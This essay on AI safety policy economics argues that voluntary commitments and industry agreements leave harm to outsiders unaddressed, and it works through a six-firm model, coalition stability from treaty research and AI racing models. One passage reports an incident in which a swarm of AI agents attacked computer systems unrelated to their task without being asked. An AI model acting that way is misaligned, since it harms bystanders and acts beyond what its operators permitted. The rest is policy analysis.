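# Voluntary AI safety commitments, harm to outsiders and the case for government targets

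## Externalities, voluntary commitments and government targets

A voluntary AI safety commitment is a promise about safety that an AI company makes, alone or with others, and can withdraw without legal penalty. The companies that build the most capable systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have made such promises since at least 2023. For example, they have promised to test new models for dangerous abilities and to add safeguards as models grow more capable. How much such promises can achieve is disputed. According to the externality argument, they are insufficient whenever part of the harm from AI falls on people outside the companies, so a government has to set the required level of safety and apply it to every firm.

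### Externalities

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who took no part in the decision that caused it. The textbook case is a factory that empties its waste into a river. The owner compares the price of a filter with what the dirty water costs the factory, which may be nothing. A fishery downstream loses its catch and a town has to treat its drinking water, but neither had a say in whether to buy the filter. The factory therefore pollutes more than it would if the owner had to pay for their losses. If he did have to pay, he would take those losses into account, which economists call *internalising* the cost.

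The English economist Arthur Pigou developed the idea in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). He distinguished an activity's return to the investor from its return to society, gave the example of railway engines whose sparks burn the woods beside the track, and proposed taxes and subsidies to bring the two returns into line. A tax discourages harm by making it more expensive. A government can also limit the amount of harm directly, for instance by setting how much waste may enter the river in a day, and a safety target for AI is a limit of that kind.

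An AI company is in the factory owner's position when it decides how much to spend on keeping its model from helping criminals. Suppose a gang uses the model to break into a hospital's network and lock the patient records. The hospital pays for the recovery and its patients wait for treatment, though none of them dealt with the company. The company may lose some reputation and have to defend a lawsuit. Another month of work on safeguards might have prevented the attack, but the company would have borne all the lost sales from the delay and received only a small part of the benefit.

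The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, cites security analyses by AI companies indicating that malicious actors and state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. AI can also harm bystanders without a criminal being involved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes an incident at OpenAI in which a swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, attacked computer systems that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and he thinks such a swarm is possible within 6–12 months.

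Bengio and colleagues treat harm to third parties as a market failure. They argue that a company has less reason to invest in safety when the harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Their example is a system that lets people create intimate images of others without consent. The victims suffer psychological and social harm that the company doesn't pay for when it develops the product. The law could make the company pay for some of that harm. But they consider it uncertain whether existing liability law suits general-purpose AI, because a victim may be unable to trace the harm to a particular design choice and because developers, application builders and users all share responsibility. They say only that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised" to reduce harm, and they recommend no policy. Their report therefore supports the starting point of the externality argument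 but does not endorse its conclusion.

Liability also has an upper limit. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, points out that no single firm could pay for a large enough catastrophe. For scale, it cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion. A firm has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the amount that would bankrupt it, because it would not pay for that damage.

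### Two gaps

A firm that takes risks with AI can harm its rivals. It can also harm outsiders, who neither make AI systems nor belong to any agreement among the makers. Public debate often conflates the two harms, although an agreement among firms can remedy the harm to rivals but not the harm to outsiders.

Firms harm their rivals partly through the market. A firm that skips a month of testing reaches customers earlier, and its competitors must then hurry too or lose business. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies wrote that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down unilaterally. One firm's accident could also ruin the whole industry. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh model two firms that each choose how fast to develop their technology while safety research advances at a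 fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capability passes the point that safety research has reached, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The firms race if that risk is low, but self-interest alone makes them hold back if it is high enough.

The only loss in this model is the firms' own lost profit. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier to sustain if the firms internalised any losses to society, but they leave those losses out. This is reasonable because they are asking when profit-seeking firms will slow down without a government. However, the model can't be used to judge whether the firms are careful enough for everyone else, even in its most cooperative outcome. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) analyses the incentive to race in more detail, dividing it into the discounting of the future, the hazard externality and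 the contest for the prize of arriving first.

Two benchmarks separate the harm firms do to each other from the harm they do to outsiders. The *industry-best level* of safety maximises the combined payoff of the firms, ignoring outsiders. The *socially best level* maximises the combined payoff of firms and outsiders. Firms that each decide alone will usually settle below the industry-best level, because each ignores the harm its risks do to the others. This shortfall is the *rivalry gap*. The *outsider gap* is the further increase in safety needed to get from the industry-best level to the socially best level.

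An agreement that every firm signs and keeps can close the rivalry gap, which also makes outsiders safer. But once the firms reach the industry-best level, they have no reason to agree to more safety, because it would cost them more than it saved them. How much this matters depends on the kind of harm. Firms have a large stake in preventing a disaster that would destroy them along with everyone else, but the attack on the hospital barely affects them.

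Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, describe the same shortfall in terms of benefits. A company pays for its safety measures itself but cannot capture all of their benefits, so the market may supply too little safety. They add that this invites free riding, in which firms benefit from others' restraint without exercising their own. An agreement with a way to check compliance can deal with free riding among its members, but it does not give them any share of the benefit that goes to the public.

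### What firms promise and what governments can require

The simplest voluntary commitment is a firm's own safety framework, a document in which the firm names dangerous capabilities and states what it will do if a model acquires them. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The frameworks differ in the risks they cover, where they set the thresholds and what happens when a model crosses one. The firm also decides how much risk is acceptable, and according to Bengio and colleagues no established mechanism exists for validating that decision before release. A firm can invite outsiders to check its conduct. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving a team of independent evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can verify whether the company keeps the promises it writes for itself.

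Competitors can also make commitments jointly, through an industry agreement. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed one, as Fauchet (2026) reports in *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*. Developers would agree on common limits to the capabilities of their systems and would not exceed them until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to Rubio-Licht (2026) in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the idea and modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves.

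Governments sometimes broker voluntary pledges. American developers made a set of safety commitments in 2023 after hearings in Congress and a meeting at the White House. In autumn 2026 the White House and leading companies released a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that it leaves companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. Such pledges remain voluntary, but the government's involvement may add a regulatory threat, the prospect of binding rules if voluntary action falls short.

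A government target, by contrast, is a level of safety or a ceiling on risk that a public authority sets and makes binding on every firm in its scope. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals from a forecasting group, gives the example of a rule that a company must incur less than 1% existential risk per month, where existential risk means human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. Independent assessors would estimate the risk. The group admits that 1% is enormously high. American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The group chose 1% by asking what the United States could achieve on its own while staying ahead of China, so the figure reflects a judgement about feasibility as well as safety.

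A performance standard sets a target that is easier to measure, such as the share of attempted attacks that a model's safeguards must withstand. A required test result also specifies the procedure that counts as proof, so a firm may not release a model until an evaluator has run the test and the model has passed. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* comes close to requiring test results. It proposes official standards for independent evaluators and government power to stop or discourage the release of a model that is seriously likely to cause a catastrophe.

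A government can set a safety goal without choosing the method. It can limit the poison in the river and let the factory decide between a filter and a cleaner process, or it can order a particular filter. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes a related distinction for AI between a high-level principle ("frontier AI systems should be safe and secure") and a specific rule, such as one that prescribes a training technique. It recommends that regulators start mainly with principles, closely supervise how developers comply, and probably add more specific rules over time. It assumes that developers are best placed to invent safety practices, but that their incentives do not match the public interest. If both assumptions hold, firms should have a good deal of say over how to become safe and much less over how safe to be. However, the principle "safe and secure"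 does not specify how safe a system must be, so letting firms interpret it for themselves leaves them with a decision that, under the externality argument, should belong to government.

The AI Futures Project's other proposals show how a rule can target a method instead of the goal. One would require companies to devote, say, 70% of their computing power to serving outside customers, leaving less for developing new models. The group calls such rules imperfect proxies for lowering risk. A company could meet the quota and still run a dangerous project with the remaining computing power. Under a risk ceiling, it would benefit from anything that made it safer, including using safer algorithms that are a tenth as efficient. But how well the ceiling works depends on how accurately assessors estimate risk.

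### The argument in steps

The externality argument in full is this:

1. A firm weighs only the harm that it bears itself.
2. An agreement among firms adds only the harm that the firms do one another.
3. Outsiders are not at the table, so nobody there bargains for them.
4. Some firms stay out of the agreement.
5. Therefore someone who answers to the outsiders must set the level of safety and bind every firm to it.

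Step 2 follows almost from logic alone. If each firm signs because the terms leave it better off, the terms will reflect only what hurts a signatory. Step 1 follows just as directly if firms pursue only their own payoff, but whether they do is an empirical question. Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit". A firm whose owners or staff care about strangers has internalised some of the harm to outsiders, and courts, insurers and customers can make it bear more. How much harm stays external has to be measured case by case.

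Particular agreements leave out outsiders and some firms, but neither omission is inevitable. A government that brokers a pledge might speak for the public, for instance, though it cannot compel anyone to stay in. The *coverage* of a commitment or rule is the share of the firms creating a risk that it binds. Fauchet thinks low coverage leads to even lower coverage because voluntary limits "reward whoever ignores them". An earlier Brookings article, *With AI we need both competition and safety*, warned that without uniform standards some enterprises would cut corners and the rest of society would bear the costs. The two omissions cause separate problems. An agreement that gives outsiders no voice falls short even if every AI firm in the world signs it, and a single large firm that refuses to sign can undo an agreement whose terms are adequate.

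Besides the first four steps, the conclusion needs the value judgement that the losses of outsiders should count, which few people would reject. It also needs the factual premise that a government will come closer to the socially best level than the firms would. Many people dispute this premise. Schuett and colleagues themselves assume that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, and Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that intervention could mainly protect the profits of established firms. The argument also leaves room for voluntary action. A second article in Lawfare quotes Amodei's view that the risks of AI call for a mix of voluntary action by companies and government action that binds everyone.

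Government targets can also leave outsiders without a say. Bengio and colleagues observe that an AI system may do harm outside the country where it was built, and that firms can move to avoid stricter rules. A US target binds firms within American jurisdiction, and the officials who set it answer to American voters. Patients harmed in a Nairobi hospital would have had no more say in that target than in the company's voluntary commitment.

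## How far an agreement among firms falls short

A model with six firms shows how large the rivalry gap and the outsider gap can be. Its numbers are arbitrary and are not based on any real company. Economists often use the same structure to model pollution, usually with countries that share the same air instead of firms.

### Six firms and everyone else

Each firm chooses an amount of safety effort, s, which can mean testing, safeguards against misuse or a later release. Effort of s units costs the firm s²/2, so the first unit costs 0.5 and the tenth costs 9.5. Costs would rise like this if firms started with the cheapest measures.

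Each unit of effort, whichever firm makes it, prevents a loss of 1 to each of the six firms and a combined loss of 14 to outsiders. A unit is therefore worth 1 to the firm that pays for it, 6 to the industry and 20 to everyone. All figures are in the same monetary unit, say millions of dollars, and payoffs measure the improvement over a world with no safety effort.

A firm acting alone adds effort until a little more would cost it as much as it saves. Extra effort saves the firm 1 per unit and costs it s per unit at effort s (the slope of s²/2), so the firm stops at s = 1. All six firms do the same, for a total of 6 units. Each firm saves 6 at a cost of 0.5, for a net gain of 5.5.

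Suppose instead that all six firms sign and keep an agreement to maximise their combined payoff. They now value a unit of effort at 6, because they add up their savings, and each makes 6 units, the industry-best level. Each firm saves 36, pays 18 and ends with 18, more than three times its payoff without the agreement.

If outsiders' losses are also counted, a unit of effort is worth 20, and the socially best level is 20 units from every firm. The table also includes an effort of 11, the most that the firms would accept if the only alternative were no agreement.

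| | Effort per firm | Total effort | Firms' joint payoff | Outsiders' gain | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm acts alone | 1 | 6 | 33 | 84 | 117 |
| All six keep an agreement | 6 | 36 | 108 | 504 | 612 |
| Highest level the firms would accept | 11 | 66 | 33 | 924 | 957 |
| Socially best level | 20 | 120 | −480 | 1,680 | 1,200 |

The agreement raises safety effort sixfold and total welfare by 495. Outsiders receive 420 of that gain, even though the firms did not consider them, so the externality argument is no reason to oppose industry agreements. The agreement closes the rivalry gap of 5 units per firm, but it leaves an outsider gap of 14.

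The agreement produces 6/20, or 30%, of the socially best effort, and the firms bear 30% of the total loss. In this model the two percentages are always equal. If outsiders lost 1 for every unit of effort not made, the socially best level would be 7, and an agreement at 6 would reach about 86% of it. If they lost 594, the socially best level would be 600, and the agreement would reach 1% of it.

The agreement falls less short on welfare than on effort, because firms take the cheapest measures first, and these usually do as much good as the expensive ones that follow. At 30% of the socially best effort, it yields 51% of the attainable welfare. The fraction lost is the square of the outsiders' share of the harm, here 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Ignoring outsiders would lose only 1% of the attainable welfare if the industry bore 90% of the harm, but 81% if it bore 10%.

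### What the firms would refuse

If the firms agreed to the socially best level of effort, each would pay 200 for its own effort and save 120, so their joint payoff would fall from 33 without any agreement to minus 480. They would be better off making no effort at all and suffering the accidents. If they care only about their own payoffs, they would refuse such an agreement even if they trusted one another completely and could verify each other's effort.

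If every firm makes the same effort s, each saves 6s and pays s²/2. Its payoff, 6s − s²/2, is highest at s = 6. Without an agreement the payoff is 5.5, which is also the payoff when every firm makes an effort of 1 or 11. Every firm prefers an agreement on any effort between those two values to no agreement. The limit on what they would agree to is therefore 11, a little over half of the socially best level.

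Firms that write their own terms will choose 6. For anything between 6 and 11, someone else, perhaps a government brokering a pledge, must draft the text and convince the firms that the only alternative is no agreement. This is hard when the firms are free to sign a laxer agreement among themselves. At 11 the firms gain nothing by signing, and all the benefit of the pledge goes to outsiders.

The firms will not go past 11 unless somebody compels or pays them. If they moved from the industry-best level to the socially best level, outsiders would gain 1,176 and the firms would lose 588. Outsiders could in principle compensate the firms and still be much better off, but millions of scattered people would struggle to organise this. A threat of regulation would also shift the limit, because the firms would then compare the agreement with the rules they expected.

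### Who signs

So far all six firms have signed. But signing is voluntary, and a firm may do better by free riding on the others' effort.

Suppose each firm first decides whether to sign. The signatories then choose the effort that maximises their combined payoff, while each other firm maximises its own. With k signatories, a unit of effort is worth k to the group, so each signatory makes k units of effort and each firm that stays out makes 1.

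| Signatories | Total effort | Payoff of a signatory | Payoff of a non-signatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | – | 5.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 12 | 7.5 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 18 | 10 | 17.5 |
| 5 | 26 | 13.5 | 25.5 |
| 6 | 36 | 18 | – |

With all six firms in the agreement, each gets a payoff of 18. A firm that left would get 25.5, because it would save nearly all the cost of its own effort while the other five made 5 units each. A second firm would then leave as well, since it would get 17.5 outside the agreement and only 13.5 inside. A third would leave to get 11.5 instead of 10. Once three are left, a signatory gets 7.5 whether it stays or leaves, so it has no reason to leave, and the three firms outside have no reason to rejoin.

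The limit of three comes from comparing what a firm saves by leaving with what it loses. A firm that leaves a group of k cuts its effort from k to 1 and saves (k² − 1)/2 = (k − 1)(k + 1)/2. Total effort falls by those k − 1 units, and by another k − 1 because each remaining signatory has one fewer firm to account for and cuts its effort by one unit. The leaver's own loss from accidents therefore grows by 2(k − 1). Dividing the saving and the loss by k − 1 shows that the firm gains by leaving if (k + 1)/2 is greater than 2, that is, if k is greater than 3.

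A stable agreement includes at most three firms. With three signatories, total effort is 12, compared with 36 if all six firms signed and 120 at the socially best level. Total welfare is 225 out of a possible 1,200. The firms that stay out free ride and do better than the signatories, so each firm would like an agreement to exist but would rather not join it.

The number of firms that sign does not depend on the size of the industry or on the loss to outsiders. In an industry of twenty such firms, three would still sign. Their agreement would raise total effort from 20 to 26, whereas an agreement among all twenty would raise it to 400.

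This result comes from research on treaties. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, studied agreements that no third party can enforce. He concluded from two models, one of them a repeated game, that such agreements can do little to improve on no cooperation when many countries share the resource. Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues (2026), in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation*, review the work that followed. An agreement is stable if no member gains by leaving and no non-member gains by joining, a test economists first devised to study price-fixing cartels. Barrett and, independently, Carraro and Siniscalco found that typically only two or three countries sign without further incentives. Later work with a different damage function raised the maximum to four.

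An agreement can achieve even less when the players differ. Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), in *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, use the same kind of costs and benefits as the six-firm model for countries that differ only in population. At most two countries form a coalition, and the largest is always one of them. If it has more than twice the population of the second largest, no country joins it. Larger coalitions form in some models with unequal players, but in one described by Grabisch and colleagues, they form only when they include countries that contribute little to the common good. A long list of signatories is therefore weak evidence of effort, because the firms that sign most readily may be those that need to change least.

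### How a larger agreement could hold

The result depends on what a firm expects to happen after it leaves. The calculation above assumes that it expects the others to continue without it. If it expected the whole agreement to collapse, it would compare its 18 inside with 5.5 outside, and all six would stay. Some economists have defended agreements that include all countries on this ground. An agreement that takes effect only when every firm has signed works in a similar way, because any firm can stop it by not signing.

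Firms may not believe the threat. If one firm left, the remaining five would each have 13.5 by continuing and 5.5 by disbanding, so they would want to continue, and the leaver knows it. Barrett's repeated game accounts for this problem by allowing only punishments that the players would not agree to call off when the time came.

Grabisch and colleagues also describe an intermediate assumption, due to Diamantoudi and Sartzetakis, in which a member foresees that its departure may prompt others. Among the six firms, this foresight can keep five together, provided that a firm with nothing to gain by leaving stays. A firm that left the group of five would prompt one more departure and end with 11.5 beside a group of three, less than the 13.5 it gave up. The sixth firm can still stay out safely because it knows that the five will stay together.

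Weaker terms also help. Suppose the signatories agree to make only half the effort that would maximise their combined payoff. Six signatories then make 3 units of effort each, and each gets a payoff of 13.5. If one left, the other five would make 2.5 units each and the leaver's payoff would be 13, so no firm gains by leaving. Total effort is 18, compared with 12 when three firms sign the stricter terms. A modest standard that every firm signs can therefore be safer than an ambitious one that few sign, although 18 is only 15% of the socially best total.

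A penalty for leaving can also hold an agreement together. In the six-firm model, a penalty above 7.5 would keep all six firms in once they had joined. Grabisch and colleagues find in their own example that such a penalty can enlarge the stable coalition, and they note that Canada left the Kyoto Protocol and the United States left the Paris Agreement after signing. For an AI company that withdraws a voluntary commitment, the penalty would have to come from its staff, its customers or damage to its reputation. But a penalty for leaving gives a firm no reason to join and, if anything, gives it a reason to hesitate.

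A firm can also free ride while staying in the agreement, and it gains more that way than by leaving. If one of the six firms signed but secretly made only 1 unit of effort while the others made 6 each, it would end with 30.5, well above the 25.5 it would have as an open non-signatory. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) uses the same reasoning to argue that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance. Access for independent evaluators, which Amodei has promised at Anthropic, helps with compliance but does not address firms that never signed.

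The analysis so far leaves out competition for customers. A firm that stays out of a real agreement might take business from the firms that sign, which would make signing even less attractive.

### Do governments free ride as the theory predicts?

Schmidt and colleagues looked for free riding in actual policy. If governments count only the damage within their own borders, large countries should do more than small ones, because they keep more of the benefit. In the standard model, a country's carbon price, its charge per tonne of emissions, is proportional to its population. Given 2020 populations, the American price should have been about 33 times the Swedish one.

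The actual prices were in the opposite order. Averaged over all emissions, the carbon price in 2020 was about $0.73 a tonne in the United States, $1.93 in Japan and $67.40 in Sweden. Across 195 countries, Schmidt and colleagues found no significant relationship between population and carbon price. The result held when they excluded China and India, when they looked only at Europe, and when they looked only at countries with a carbon price and controlled for income, quality of government, dependence on fossil fuels and expected climate damage.

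They conclude that free riding may not be the main reason for weak climate policy, and they suggest fear of foreign competition, lobbying by affected industries and lack of public support as alternatives. Their test misses emissions cuts made through subsidies or regulations that don't show up in a carbon price. It may also not carry over to companies, which answer to shareholders rather than to voters who may care about people abroad. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat the number three as a forecast. It also affects the choice of remedy, because if AI firms hold back on safety mainly for fear of losing customers, a rule that binds their competitors may be enough to change their behaviour, even if none of them is free riding.

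Schmidt and colleagues also consider a government that weighs the welfare of the whole world. Its policy would not depend on the size of its country. In the six-firm model, a firm that counted everybody's losses as its own would make 20 units of effort, whatever the others did. With the other five at 1 each, total effort would be 25, twice what a stable agreement of three achieves. This gives some support to the hope that a conscientious company can make a difference. But the company would pay 200 and save itself 25, and would have to keep doing so while its competitors paid 0.5 each.

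### If a catastrophe would also ruin the firms

The outsider gap is so large because outsiders bear 14 of every 20 units of loss. That figure may seem wrong for the worst disasters. If an AI system killed everyone, it would kill the people who built it, and their shares would be worth nothing. On this view, the owners already have every reason to prevent extinction, and a government target would only require them to do what they already want to do.

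Each of the six firms also suffers from every accident, but each still stops at 1 unit of effort when it acts alone, because it weighs the whole cost of its effort against only a twentieth of the benefit.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) build this objection into their model in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. A single developer sells an AI system to N households. Each sale harms every household and the developer equally, for instance through fraud or political polarisation. The developer counts only the harm to itself, so it releases the system if a user's benefit exceeds the expected harm to one person. Release is good for society only if that benefit exceeds the expected harm to all N + 1 of them combined. In a country of a million households, the developer would accept about a million times as much risk as the public should.

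The developer and society both want the system released if the harm is very small, and both want it withdrawn if the harm is so large that even one person's share outweighs a user's benefit. The developer's fear for itself does prevent release in the second case. For harms between these two levels, the developer goes ahead although society would rather it did not, and this range grows with the population.

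The harm from extinction can also be expressed in dollars, although financial losses would hardly matter in that case. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses this figure to derive a willingness to pay of $100,000 per person to avoid a 1% risk of death. At that rate, a company's 5,000 owners and employees would together pay $500 million to avoid the risk, and the roughly 340 million people of the United States would pay $34 trillion. Even if the company's people valued their own lives at a hundred times the official figure, their total would be $50 billion, about 0.15% of the American one. A project that put everyone at a 1% risk could therefore look worthwhile to them even if its cost to the country far exceeded its benefits.

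Jones stresses how much even selfish people should want to spend. In his baseline case, the risk of extinction over the coming decade is 1% and spending could remove at most half of it. Even with no weight on future generations, the best policy is then to spend 15.8% of national income a year on reducing the risk. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averages 8.1%, though it is zero in about a third of them because the risk is tiny or the spending does little.

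Jones calculates what each person would want if everyone paid, so his result doesn't show that self-interest is enough. The risk in his model falls with the combined spending of the whole population, so one person who spent a sixth of his income alone would achieve almost nothing. Jones ends by noting "huge externalities to the actions taken by the A.I. labs" and calls the outcome without intervention almost certainly inefficient. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he says the labs are in a classic prisoner's dilemma, in which each reasons that slowing down would not prevent a disaster that the others might cause.

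The objection succeeds under some conditions. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) assumes that everyone gains equally from the growth that AI brings and that everyone dies if AI goes wrong. The size of the population then cancels out of the calculation. A single person with an average share of the gains and the danger would make the same choice as the whole of humanity, so it would be safe to let that person decide. An AI firm's owners, however, bear an average share of the danger but receive far more than an average share of the profits.

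Even if the harm were shared equally, the person deciding would have to see the risk as others see it. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are at least as optimistic as the public about the harm. In the extreme case, a developer who thinks the harm impossible will always release, however much of it he would suffer. Fear of a shared catastrophe restrains only those who expect one. Similarly, the rival firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model hold back only if the risk is high enough.

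Attitudes to risk matter just as much. In one of the cases in *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI raises growth to 10% a year and brings a 1% annual risk of extinction. With logarithmic utility, a standard assumption in which the value of extra income falls slowly as people get richer, the best choice is to accept a total risk of about one in three in return for a 55-fold rise in living standards. If the value of extra income falls faster, the acceptable risk drops to 4%, or to 2% if it falls faster still. In slides on this work, Jones (2025) wonders whether entrepreneurs are "not very risk averse". If so, they might sincerely choose a gamble that most of the people exposed to it would reject. But in the same model, rich people should be more cautious than poor people, because they gain little from more income and have comfortable lives to lose.

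The objection is stronger for accidents that mainly harm the industry. A system that corrupted its developer's own code, or a scandal that frightened customers away from every AI product, would harm the firms much more than outsiders. If the firms bear 90% of such a loss, an agreement that all of them keep brings their effort to within a tenth of the socially best level. The agreement would still have to attract firms and keep them from leaving.

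### Benefits that firms do not capture

Firms also don't capture all the good they do. A patient who would have paid $1,000 for a diagnosis may get it from an AI system for $20, and she keeps the other $980 of value. Other companies copy a successful product and drive down its price. Gans (2024) points out that economists who study innovation therefore usually worry that firms develop and adopt new technology too slowly. If a safety measure delays a useful product, outsiders lose some of these benefits, and the firm has no more reason to count that loss than to count the harm from accidents.

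The six-firm model can take this into account. Suppose each unit of safety effort spares outsiders a loss of 14, as before, but also costs them 5 in delayed benefits. The net gain to everyone is then 15 per unit, and the socially best level falls from 20 to 15. If the delay costs outsiders 14, the socially best level is 6, which is the level the firms' own agreement sets. If it costs them more than 14, the agreement sets the level too high. The case for a stricter government target therefore depends on outsiders' net loss, and a regulator who counts only the harms will set the target too high.

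Some safety measures delay benefits much more than others. A filter that stops a model from explaining how to culture a dangerous virus takes almost nothing away from ordinary users, so the original figure of 20 is still roughly right for a measure like that. Postponing a whole generation of models by a year would deprive patients, students and businesses of whatever they would have gained in that year. A single "level of safety" hides this difference. The public might well want much more filtering than firms would agree on among themselves, but only slightly more postponement.

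The two best-known economic models of the subject leave out benefits that firms do not capture. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that the developer is a monopolist who charges each user the full value of the product. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that firms keep the full value of what they produce as profit. In both models, unregulated firms move too fast, but this result would be harder to reach if customers kept part of the value.

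Firms are too willing to take on risky projects when their share of the benefits exceeds their share of the harm, and too reluctant when it is smaller. Suppose a project has benefits of 100 and expected harm of 150, so society should reject it. A firm that captures 20% of the benefits and bears 5% of the harm compares 20 with 7.5 and goes ahead. If the expected harm were only 50, the project would be worthwhile, but a firm that captures 2% of the benefits and bears 5% of the harm would compare 2 with 2.5 and give up.

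In the model of Guerreiro and colleagues, the developer bears 1/(N + 1) of the harm. Its neglect of harm to others and its neglect of benefits to others would cancel out only if it captured an equally small share of the benefits. For harms spread thinly over a whole population, uncaptured benefits weaken the argument for regulation without overturning it. The outcome could easily be different for a product whose makers compete fiercely on price and pay for most of the damage it does.

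The benefits of AI may be very large. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones finds that higher consumption alone justifies little risk under realistic assumptions about how quickly extra income loses its value to people, but that longer lives justify far more. If AI halved the death rate as well as raising growth to 10%, the acceptable one-off risk of extinction would rise from about 5% to 29% in one case and from about 2% to 27% in another, because dying of cancer is as bad for a person as being killed by AI. However, his figures only compare building a dangerous system with never building it. They leave out the option of waiting until the technology is safer, which a company has when it decides whether to do another six months of safety work.

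Large benefits can even be a reason for more care. Jones notes in his later paper that progress driven by AI would make the lives at risk more valuable, which raises the amount worth spending to protect them. Acemoglu and Lensman reach a related result in a model where a new technology may turn out to be disastrous and some sectors that have adopted it cannot go back. Society learns about the danger as time passes without a disaster. In their model, if the possible damage is large and grows with the power of the technology, society should adopt it more slowly when progress is faster.

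Acemoglu and Lensman illustrate this with a 20% chance that the technology is disastrous, damage between one and five times a sector's output, and a 50% chance that a sector will be stuck. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the technology brings growth of 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it brings 3.8%. Where the damage is smaller than the benefits, faster progress is a reason to adopt sooner. They also grant that quick adoption could be right if rules or other safeguards prevented misuse.

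Firms in the model adopt sooner than is best for society because they take only part of the damage into account. In the illustration they count only its square root, so a sector whose failure would cost society four times its output treats the loss as twice its output. Firms may also adopt first in the wrong sectors. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. The platforms would then be among the first to adopt the technology, even though it would be better for society if they waited.

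## What models of competing AI firms show

The six-firm model leaves out the race to be first, in which a cautious firm can lose its place in the market. Models of this race usually start from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016), in which several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. A team that skimps on safety is more likely to win and, if it wins, more likely to cause a catastrophe. Later models differ mainly in how a catastrophe happens and whom it hurts, and some reach opposite conclusions.

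### When fear of disaster slows the race

The two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can race, pause or do anything in between, and can change speed at any time. The progress of safety research sets a threshold, which rises more slowly than a firm advances at full speed. *Pacing* means keeping level with this threshold. Once either firm passes it, both face the same hazard, which is the risk per unit of time of a disaster that ends their profits.

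In one of their examples, a firm at full speed gains one unit of capability per period, while safety research advances by half a unit. A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profit by 2 per period, and its rival's lowers it by 1. Each firm's profit therefore grows by 1 per period if both race and by 0.5 if both pace. The firms discount future profits at a rate of 3.

A growing stream of profit is worth its current level divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. A constant hazard adds to the discount rate, because a disaster may prevent later profits. If current profit is 1, pacing is worth 1/(3 − 0.5) = 0.40 to each firm, and racing is worth 1/(3 + h − 1), where h is the hazard above the threshold. Pacing together pays better if h exceeds 0.5, which is the profit growth each firm gives up when both slow down.

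| Hazard per period | Value to each firm if both pace | Value to each firm if both race | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.400 | 0.435 | They race |
| 0.9 | 0.400 | 0.345 | They may do either |
| 1.2 | 0.400 | 0.313 | They hold back |

A firm is certain to hold back only when the hazard is above 1, because it loses more by slowing down alone than by slowing down together with its rival. Halving its own speed reduces its profit growth by 1, while the rival's progress hurts it as much as before. If a firm leads by a tenth of a unit, it could slow down until its rival catches up and then race. At a hazard of 0.9, this is worth 0.340 to the leader, slightly less than the 0.345 from racing at once. At 1.2, it is worth 0.322, more than the 0.313 from racing at once, so the leader would slow down even if it expected its rival never to do so.

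Between 0.5 and 1, the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Both would rather pace, and each can keep the other pacing by threatening to race forever after any breach. This threat is believable, unlike the threat to disband in the six-firm model, because once one firm races for good, the other does best to race too.

Firms that are already far beyond the threshold may not pause. An existing model stays dangerous during a pause, so the firms would give up growth and still face the hazard until safety research caught up. At a hazard of 0.9, two equally advanced firms would wait for safety research only if it would catch up within about 0.12 of a period; otherwise, both would do better to keep racing. Restraint is therefore easier to start early. It also becomes easier if safety research speeds up, because the firms then give up less by keeping to its pace. If safety research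 advanced by 0.8 units per period instead of 0.5, the two limits of 0.5 and 1 would fall to 0.2 and 0.4.

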